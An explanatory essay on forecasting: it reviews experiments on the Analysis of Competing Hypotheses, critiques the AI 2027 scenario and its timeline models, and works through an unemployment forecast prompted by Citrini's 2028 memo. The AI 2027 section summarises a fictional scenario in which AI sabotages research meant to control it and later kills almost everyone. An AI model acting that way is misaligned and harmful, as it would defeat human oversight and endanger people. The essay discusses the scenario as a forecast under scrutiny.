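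The layout of the matrix may also matter. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, participants were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were listed down the side than when they were listed across the top, as in Heuer's matrix.

### Does ACH make probabilities more accurate?

Mandel and colleagues gave the tribe problem to 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it. The others could use any method they liked.

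Both groups did badly. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the group without ACH and 177% in the group with it. The average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the correct probability was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Picking numbers at random would have given a gap of 33. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance, so the study is better evidence that ACH didn't help much than that it did harm.

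ACH did help analysts judge which facts were useful. Their ratings of the twelve facts correlated with a mathematical measure of usefulness at 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. But analysts who rated the facts better gave more accurate answers about the tribes only in the group that did not use ACH. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH users looked carefully at each row and then had only the crude scoring rule to combine the rows.

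Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Only 5 of the ACH users followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Most of the rest added up the evidence for and against each tribe, which is more sensible but is not what ACH prescribes.

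Dhami and colleagues also found that 20 of the 25 ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 non-users who ranked all four. Nine ACH users and eight non-users correctly chose the Conda as the most likely tribe. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The analysts might have done better if they had followed the instructions more closely. Karvetski and Mandel's experiment partly tested this by leading people through rating the evidence and adding up the ratings step by step. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees online and gave each six graffiti cases, with or without ACH. The evidence was expressed in words such as "likely", as it often is in real reports, and participants had already said what probabilities they took the words to mean. The researchers could therefore compare each person's answers with what followed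 from that person's own reading of the evidence.

ACH made no difference to how close people came to those answers. In both groups, the sum of the probabilities for gang member and street artist was 13 to 21 points too high on average, and people moved much less from 50% than their own reading of the evidence justified. Some cases were the same as others but with the two hypotheses swapped, so the answers should have matched. They differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 without it, and the difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant.

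ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, his claim should get the same mark in both columns, and Heuer designed step 3 to catch this kind of evidence. But users gave a better mark to whichever hypothesis the informant had named. Karvetski and Mandel estimated that such a claim had about a third as much effect as one that was certain to be true.

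Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin ran another experiment in which people gave their probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterward, their probabilities were less coherent, and the averages of several people's answers were less accurate. ACH users also tended to count two facts that always occur together as two pieces of evidence. An intelligence analyst who did this would count a report twice because two agencies had passed it on.

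### Adjusting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues improved the analysts' answers to the tribe problem by adjusting them to add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which adds up to 120%. The nearest set of figures that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, which is 5 points less for each tribe. Adjusting everyone's answers reduced the average gap from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH users more, because their totals had been further from 100%, and afterward the two groups were about equally accurate.

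Dividing each figure by the total worked slightly better, leaving a gap of 13 points. The same method gave a misleading result in the example about Canada's breakup, but it does less harm when the problem fixes the list of hypotheses in advance, as it does here.

Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the gap to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of that gain, and giving more weight to analysts with more coherent answers didn't help further.

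These gains are less impressive when compared with simple alternatives. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average gap of about 13 points, smaller than the gap for either group's original answers. Someone who used the tribes' shares of the population would have had a gap of about 10, almost as good as the average of 50 analysts. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers helped to put the tribes in the right order, and averaging random numbers didn't, so the analysts' answers contained some information that no single answer showed clearly.

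Some evidence also comes from real forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite Stastny and Lehner's 2018 study of a classified prediction market, where US analysts could see and respond to their colleagues' combined estimates. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than the ones analysts had made on the same questions in the usual way.

### The case for keeping ACH

Real analysts almost never get a problem like the four tribes, with every hypothesis listed and every probability exact. Mandel and colleagues expected this objection and replied that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Their reply seems right about the scoring, because vague evidence only makes the marks harder to choose, and the graffiti cases had vague evidence.

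The reply is weaker for step 1. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, so their tests couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of ones they would otherwise miss. All 25 analysts who didn't use ACH named all four tribes, but they had just read about them. The car mechanics who underestimated every cause missing from a fault tree had no list of those causes, and a prompt to write one might have helped them more than any scoring rule.

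Heuer illustrated what ACH could do with India's 1998 nuclear tests, which came after US intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. He argued that analysts using ACH would have considered the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would have asked whether they could expect to detect them. This is plausible, but he made the argument after the tests. An analyst could have written down the same hypothesis in any earlier year when India tested nothing.

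Defenders also value the matrix as an audit trail. It records which evidence an analyst considered and how she interpreted it, so two people who disagree can find the row where their interpretations differ. Even if the calculation is wrong, someone else can use the record to correct it. But the conclusion has to follow from the matrix. In Dhami and colleagues' study, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix, whereas all 16 of the other analysts who had used a comparable scoring system reached one that followed from their scores.

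Analysts could keep the matrix and replace the scoring. Heuer suggested filling each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. With a prior probability at the top of each column, the matrix would contain everything needed for Bayes' rule, at least when the pieces of evidence are independent. Analysts would need some training, but perhaps not much. In a 2015 study by Mandel, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had called more probable, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

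### ACH with language models

Researchers are now giving parts of this work to language models. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that lets an analyst write two rival judgments about the next five years and compare both with a collection of documents. Its designers evaluated it with example problems from intelligence, law and medicine and with feedback from experts. This evaluation can show whether analysts find the tool useful, but not whether their judgments become more accurate.

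*Before the Action* (2026) tests how well language models come up with hypotheses, the step that the experiments with people left out. One technique the models can use is an ACH matrix. Another is to assume that a different outcome has happened and work backward to its causes. Doing this makes the outcome seem more likely to people, so a model's probabilities would need checking afterward.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), several language-model agents work separately, using different techniques, to find the cause of a software fault in self-driving heavy vehicles. Each has to list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none, much as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to write a reason against their own answer. The system ranks a cause higher when several agents arrive at it. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent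 they are, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes.

Filling in the matrix's cells may be harder for a language model than thinking of the hypotheses for its columns. UNH's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards for US intelligence reports. The models got some of their best ratings for analyzing alternatives but struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions.

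Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that generative AI models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give them too much weight. An analyst can check for this by reversing the outcome, as Lazarsfeld did with his list of findings, and by asking the model to argue for the other hypotheses in the matrix.

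## How detailed stories about AI have fared as forecasts

Nobody has a base rate for AI that outperforms people at everything, so some forecasters have written scenarios instead. Two drew a great deal of attention, one from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027, and one from February 2026 in which AI ruins the economy by 2028. Enough dates in the first have now passed to compare it with events and with forecasts made without a scenario.

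### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from 2025 onward. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote the scenario.

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) are impressive but unreliable. By early 2027 they can do nearly all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals the company's best model. The agents also speed up AI research, which leads to better agents, which speed it up further. Within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at every intellectual task.

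Signs appear that the AI is sabotaging research meant to control it, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In the one the group thought more likely, the race with China continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and ends up with an AI that does what people want.

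Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland described where his group's numbers came from. The group forecast the growth in computing power early on and put those figures straight into the story. When they began writing in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, meaning he gave even odds of superhuman AI by then. The group built its statistical models of the date later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so it used the models mainly to explain its reasoning.

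Lifland didn't expect the details to come true. "Anything you say individually will be unlikely," he said. For example, the group had to give the AI a specific goal, and he recalled putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

He also described a problem with picking the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, each month will most likely be ordinary, so a story written this way never contains anything extraordinary. But the chance of at least one such event in five years is 84%. The group tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more strange events.

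### The most likely year and the median

Many people took the title of AI 2027 as a confident prediction. The year in the title was the mode of a forecast, meaning the single most likely year, which can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 70% chance that superhuman AI won't have arrived by the end of that year, and her median is 2029.

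When the scenario came out, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI moves faster than in about four out of five futures he could imagine.

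AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspaper articles that compared the mode of the group's old forecast with the median of a newer one. This comparison made the group seem to have changed its mind more than it had.

### Multiplying the steps

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI 2027 persuaded mainly through storytelling technique. He compared the technique's effect to the Linda problem and objected that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for other scenarios. He supposed that the story needed eight unlikely events to happen, assumed they were independent, and gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous. The chance of all eight happening would then be about 4 in 100 billion.

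That result depends almost entirely on the 5% and on the assumption of independence. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight happening would be 0.4%. At 80% each, it would be 17%. The steps are probably not independent, since an AI that does most of a laboratory's programming makes further rapid progress more likely.

Marcus is right that the whole story is improbable, and Lifland would agree. But multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives only the probability that everything happens as written. AI could become superhuman in 2027, or escape human control, without China stealing a model first.

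Marcus also argued that if any step came late, every later step would too, and concluded that people have years, if not decades, longer than the scenario implies. But a step that arrives six months late delays the story by only six months, so he needed other evidence to argue for decades. He had some in earlier predictions that failed. People heard in 2012 that they would all have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that chatbots would stop making things up within months. These failures give a rough base rate for promises about AI, and they led him to think that AI agents were unlikely to be reliable enough to advance AI research by the end of 2025.

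His complaint about missing alternatives is only partly fair, because the group wrote two endings and ran a contest for rival scenarios. But both endings branch from the same events in 2027, so the second doesn't help a reader who doubts those events.

According to AXRP's interview, while working on the second ending the group spent some time looking for a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it needed governments to behave in ways they found hard to believe. When stories are easy to tell, failing to find a realistic one is evidence against that outcome, but the evidence is weaker here because only a handful of people with similar views were looking.

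### The model behind the date

The group had published its statistical models with the story, so critics could check them. A blogger called titotal checked the model used to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming that a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

One version of the model used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take a skilled person. The model used the length at which the AI succeeded 80% of the time. The horizon had been doubling regularly, and the group extended the trend to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need.

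The forecast gave 45% weight to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the central estimate, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65 months. Infinitely many such doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, in total. The curve therefore passes any threshold for superhuman coding within 45 months, even if today's AI can handle only tasks that take a person a millionth of a second. The result depends very little on how capable AI already is.

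titotal also pointed out that many different curves fit the past measurements and lead to different dates. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group agreed. A curve that fits past data is in the same position as a story that fits the known facts.

So the group defended its curve with a different argument. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI can be built with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than by regular doublings. The group now thought it should have given this kind of growth a probability above 45%. The argument gives good reason to expect the doublings to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that they have started to, or that 10% is the right figure.

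The model had also fitted the past badly, mostly because of a programming error. After the group fixed the error, the accelerating curve fitted much better. They put this down to luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The story stayed the same after these corrections and was just as convincing to read.

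The group replied that a flawed model is better than "vibes", since people have to act on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, even if she never puts a number on it. This is a good defense of publishing the model, but readers who took the 55% at face value were still misled.

### How the predictions turned out

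In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would take about 32 months and happen at the end of 2027.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
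| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The grade depends partly on how the predictions are averaged and which time-horizon curve is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, whereas averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group meant to publish, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the story began, and judged the predicted speedup, the part Marcus had doubted most, to be behind schedule.

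Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. In the scenario, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to attract users. This was fairly easy to foresee in April 2025, since OpenAI already had an agent on the market.

By July 2026, preliminary figures put the pace nearer 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

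The group graded its own work, and so far it has graded only the part of the story that people disagreed about least. But progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace is much more likely if AI is on track to automate research within a few years than if progress was about to stall, so it is real evidence about speed. It is almost no evidence about whether a superhuman AI would turn on people, because the early years of the story would look the same either way.

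### Changing the forecast without changing the story

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept revising their forecasts, but the story did not change. The table shows the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
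| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians earlier again, by about a year and a half. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at internal performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

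In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

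When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong. The measurement was uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

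Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion by extending other trends. Extending the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks AI had taken over gave late 2027. These results roughly agree, but they would be more reassuring if they depended less on one company.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. Some people expect AI to become superhuman at research and then stall because data from other fields is slow to collect. They would have expected the same speedup at Anthropic, so the finding gives them no reason to change their minds. He also proposed another explanation for the speedup, that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate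 from that used for experiments.

The reasons the group gave for these revisions were mostly measurements or corrected errors. Lifland's earlier change, from a median of 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, had a weaker basis. He thinks he made it at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AI sooner. Many of those people had presumably influenced one another, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

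The story did make it possible to check the group's thinking, because a story has to include dates and amounts that a general argument can leave out. It also attracted readers. Lifland said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which might be useful for a reader who had never considered the possibility. But the feeling would have been just as strong if the date had been wrong by ten years.

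### Forecasters who told no story

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, rated AI 2027, a detailed scenario, among the most accurate forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is some evidence against the idea that stories mislead people, because if they did, forecasters who avoid them should do better.

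Todd had been on a forecasting panel called LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and he compared its forecasts and others with the results:

- Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026. It got there in April.
- Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

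Todd made similar mistakes. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

The experts' worst miss also concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted progress of this kind, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

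Todd thinks his forecasts were too low partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether that would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady trend of this kind, a score takes about as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, but he had expected it to go from 10% to about 12% in that time.

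The superforecasters may have made the same mistake. Base rates worked well in Tetlock's tournament, but the long-run average is too low when a trend has recently become steeper. A forecaster then has to decide which part of the past to count.

In a joint write-up with the AI Futures Project, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most expected that AI would be able to do every task better than people by 2040.

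| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
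| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were accurate on two of the tests of ability, too high on one and too low on two. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better or worse overall than the others, so a forecaster's general view of where AI was heading made little difference to accuracy over a single year.

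Some of the forecasters' errors came from small causal stories. On Cybench, many reasoned that a high score would suggest an AI was good at hacking and bring scrutiny, so companies would avoid publishing high scores. The argument was sensible, but companies published high scores anyway. Some of those who expected a surge of public concern reasoned that job losses would cause it. On revenue, many started from a figure that was already out of date and assumed it would double or triple each year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

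### Does this record vindicate stories?

AI 2027 was a better guide to 2025 and 2026 than most superforecasters were. Kokotajlo and colleagues differed from the superforecasters both in telling a story and in expecting fast progress. The people in Epoch AI's survey also expected fast progress and forecast the tests of ability well, but they told no long story. The expectation of fast progress alone may therefore explain the scenario's success. Apparently nobody has tested this by comparing forecasters who extended the same trend with and without writing a scenario.

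A scenario that predicts fast progress will also look good in a period when everything moves fast, much as Tetlock's hedgehogs looked farsighted when one of their bold forecasts came true. At least two other people wrote detailed AI scenarios before AI 2027, and a fair count of how such scenarios have fared would include theirs.

Kokotajlo's record is some defense against this suspicion. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, his *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted AI that writes out its reasoning step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The correct predictions alone are weak evidence, because people singled him out after they came true. *AI 2027* is a better test because many people were already watching him when he published it. His two successes are a reason to trust his judgment of AI trends,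 but they would be one even if he had published only the numbers.

All of this is consistent with the argument about likelihood ratios, which applies to lowering a forecast as well as to raising it. Someone who cut their estimate of the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 from 20% to 5% because AI 2027 read like a thriller also made a mistake.

### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In this imagined future, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and US unemployment has reached 10.2%. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Software firms fail because their customers can use AI to write their own programs.

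US shares fell that week. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

The fall in prices also fits several other explanations. Some investors may have learned from the essay how AI could lead to mortgage defaults, in which case selling was reasonable. Others may have sold because they expected the essay to frighten everyone else. Or shares may have been falling anyway, since AI had already set off several waves of selling in the previous year.

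*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the trading firm's rebuttal to Citrini. Frank Flight, who wrote the rebuttal, remarked that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead. Citrini had written that software and consulting jobs were already collapsing, but Flight cited data showing that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable.

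These figures are strong evidence against a collapse in early 2026 but much weaker evidence against one in 2028, because companies might well hire more engineers while they build the systems that later replace them.

Flight also argued that the price of computing could limit how fast AI spreads. Replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power than companies now use. If demand pushed the price of computing above the cost of a human worker, companies would keep the worker. That would limit the spiral, and people can check the claim by watching the price.

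His main economic argument was a story with the opposite ending. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall, people can afford more, and businesses invest their higher profits. He wrote that this had happened with every big technology from the steam engine to the internet. Citrini's ending would require income from work to collapse and the owners of AI to spend none of their gains.

That is probably true of a complete collapse, but a smaller fall in spending could cause a recession. In an invented example, workers earn 60 of every 100 dollars and spend 90% of their income, while owners earn 40 and spend 40% of theirs. Together they spend 70 dollars. If AI moves 10 dollars from workers to owners, they spend 65, and total spending falls unless businesses invest at least 5 dollars more. The real disagreement is about whether they would, and neither story answers that question.

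The history is less one-sided than Flight suggested. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen calls the Engels' pause. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised a repeat of this as a third possibility, in which AI makes the economy richer but most workers see little of the gain for decades. People can therefore cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for either a boom or a long squeeze on wages.

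The date in Citrini's story is still more than a year away. When AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, one explanation was that companies might never earn back what they were spending on AI, whereas in Citrini's story shares fall because AI works too well. A further fall in share prices would fit either explanation, but mass layoffs of office workers replaced by AI would be hard to explain if AI had disappointed.

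## How to weigh a story in an AI forecast

In Citrini's imagined memo, US unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. Anyone will be able to check that, so a forecaster who has just read the memo can ask how far it should move her own estimate. She can work this out in seven steps:

1. Fix the outcome and the date.
2. Start from a base rate and from where things stand now.
3. Spend a set time writing rival stories, including some that end differently.
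4. Sort the stories by outcome.
5. Divide 100% among them, and keep some of it for a catch-all.
6. Multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for the original story, which is near 1 if the rivals came easily.
7. Name observations that would tell the stories apart, and update on those.

Experiments support some of these steps, such as starting from a base rate and making the probabilities add up to 100%, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence. The example below uses real official statistics, but the forecaster's probabilities are invented.

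### What has to happen

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the labor force includes only people who have a job or have recently looked for one. Someone who loses a job and gives up looking is therefore not counted. The forecaster has to decide whether she is asking about lost jobs or the official rate. She chooses the official rate because it settles the question without argument, and she asks whether it will be above 10.0% in any month from December 2026 to June 2028.

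She also has to say which version of the rate she means, because the government revises it. *Issues in Labor Statistics* (2010), a government bulletin, gave 10.1% for October 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012) gave 10.0% for the same month, which would not count. She will use the figures as they stand in July 2028, when the June figure comes out.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. About 6.9 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.5 million. If the labor force stays the same size, a rate of 10.1% means 17.2 million unemployed. To reach that, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 545,000 a month for 19 months.

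### Several base rates for one question

Official monthly figures for the unemployment rate begin in 1948. Since then the rate has been above 10% in two periods. The first ran from September 1982 to June 1983 and peaked at 10.8%. The second began in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed the rate to 14.8%, and lasted four months. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists 14.8% as the highest rate on record. About 5% of all 19-month stretches since 1948 include at least one month above 10%. If the 2010 figure for October 2009 had not been revised down, there would be a third period and the share would be about 7%.

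Other comparison classes give other answers:

| Comparison class | Share with a rate above 10% |
|---|---|
| All 19-month stretches since 1948 | 5% |
| The same, without the pandemic | 3% |
| All 19-month stretches since 1890 | roughly 17% |
| Today's 4.0% plus the rise in each major recession from 1974 to 2009 | 0% |

The third row is so much higher because the depressions of the 1890s and 1930s lasted for years. History News Network's *Just How Bad is 6% Unemployment?* lists an average of 14.6% as late as 1940. The last row is based on the size of past rises. Unemployment rose by 3.6 points in the 1981–82 recession, by 4.2 points in the 1974–75 recession, and by 5 points between December 2007 and October 2009. Adding even the largest of these rises, which took 22 months, to 4.0% gives only 9.0%.

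Each reference class has some merit. Leaving out the pandemic makes sense for someone who wants to know what AI will do, but this question counts unemployment from any cause. The years before 1948 include more disasters, but the economy then had much weaker protection against them. The recessions fit today's starting point best, since the 1982 peak followed a recession that began with unemployment already at 7.2%, but there have been very few recessions.

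Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, describe a general problem with forecasting from past events. Large classes of events give steadier estimates, but a more specific question leaves fewer events to count. Every class also contains only past events, so it misleads when the system that produced them has changed. For example, no earlier period had software that could do much of an office worker's job.

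A forecaster has to choose which reference classes to use, but she can make it harder to favor the ones that give the answer she wants. She should choose them before calculating the probability each one gives, and report the range of those probabilities along with her final estimate. Here the range is 0% to 17%, and her final estimate is 4%.

### Writing rivals against the clock

The forecaster now spends half an hour writing as many stories as she can about unemployment up to June 2028. She draws partly on news that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell anyway because 178,000 people left the labor force.

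Commentators offered explanations within hours. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), the economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong". He thought that almost everyone who wanted a job had one, so firms couldn't find anyone to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that high interest rates and inflation were making employers cautious. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker pointed out that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Someone who expects AI to take office jobs could also cite the lost jobs as evidence. Because the report fits all of these stories, its likelihood ratio for any one of them is near 1.

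By the end of the half hour she has seven stories, which she sorts by whether they end above 10%:

| Story | Above 10%? | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces office workers, who stop spending, and the slump feeds itself | Yes | 3% |
| The AI investment boom collapses and takes the banks with it | Yes | 1.5% |
| Something sudden from outside, as in 2020 | Yes | 1.5% |
| An ordinary recession, with a peak somewhere below 10% | No | 22% |
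| AI takes many jobs, but the people who lose them retire, give up looking or find other work | No | 18% |
| Companies adopt AI slowly and little changes | No | 30% |
| AI makes products cheaper, demand grows and firms hire | No | 14% |
| Catch-all | Split | 10% |

Sorting the stories by the answer they lead to, rather than by how well AI turns out, shows that AI can do a great deal of damage and the answer can still be no, as in the fifth story. Something similar may already be happening, whatever the cause. The labor force shrank by about a million people over the year to November, and if all of them had been counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be 4.6% instead of 4.0%.

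Either answer to a yes-or-no question can come about in ways the forecaster hasn't listed, so she has to split the catch-all between "yes" and "no" rather than treat it as a third outcome. She gives one of its ten points to "yes", which brings her forecast to 7% for unemployment above 10% and 93% against.

Her 7% is the 4% base rate plus another 3%. The financial collapse, the outside shock and the one point for the catch-all make up the 4%, since history contains events of those kinds. She adds the 3% for AI replacing office workers because history contains nothing like it. If she believed that a past recession already covered this case, she would have to count the 3% as part of the 4%.

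### What the memo adds

She thought of rival stories easily, and Citadel Securities took only days to produce a competent one with the opposite ending, which Lichtenberg reported on four days after the memo appeared. So she gives the memo's existence a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Her 7% probability is odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by 1.1 raises the odds to 0.083 and the probability to about 7.6%.

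She should avoid counting the memo twice. If she put 3% on the office-worker story only because she had just read a gripping version of it, the 3% already includes the memo's effect and the ratio should be 1. This is a good reason to write the table before reading the memo, when possible.

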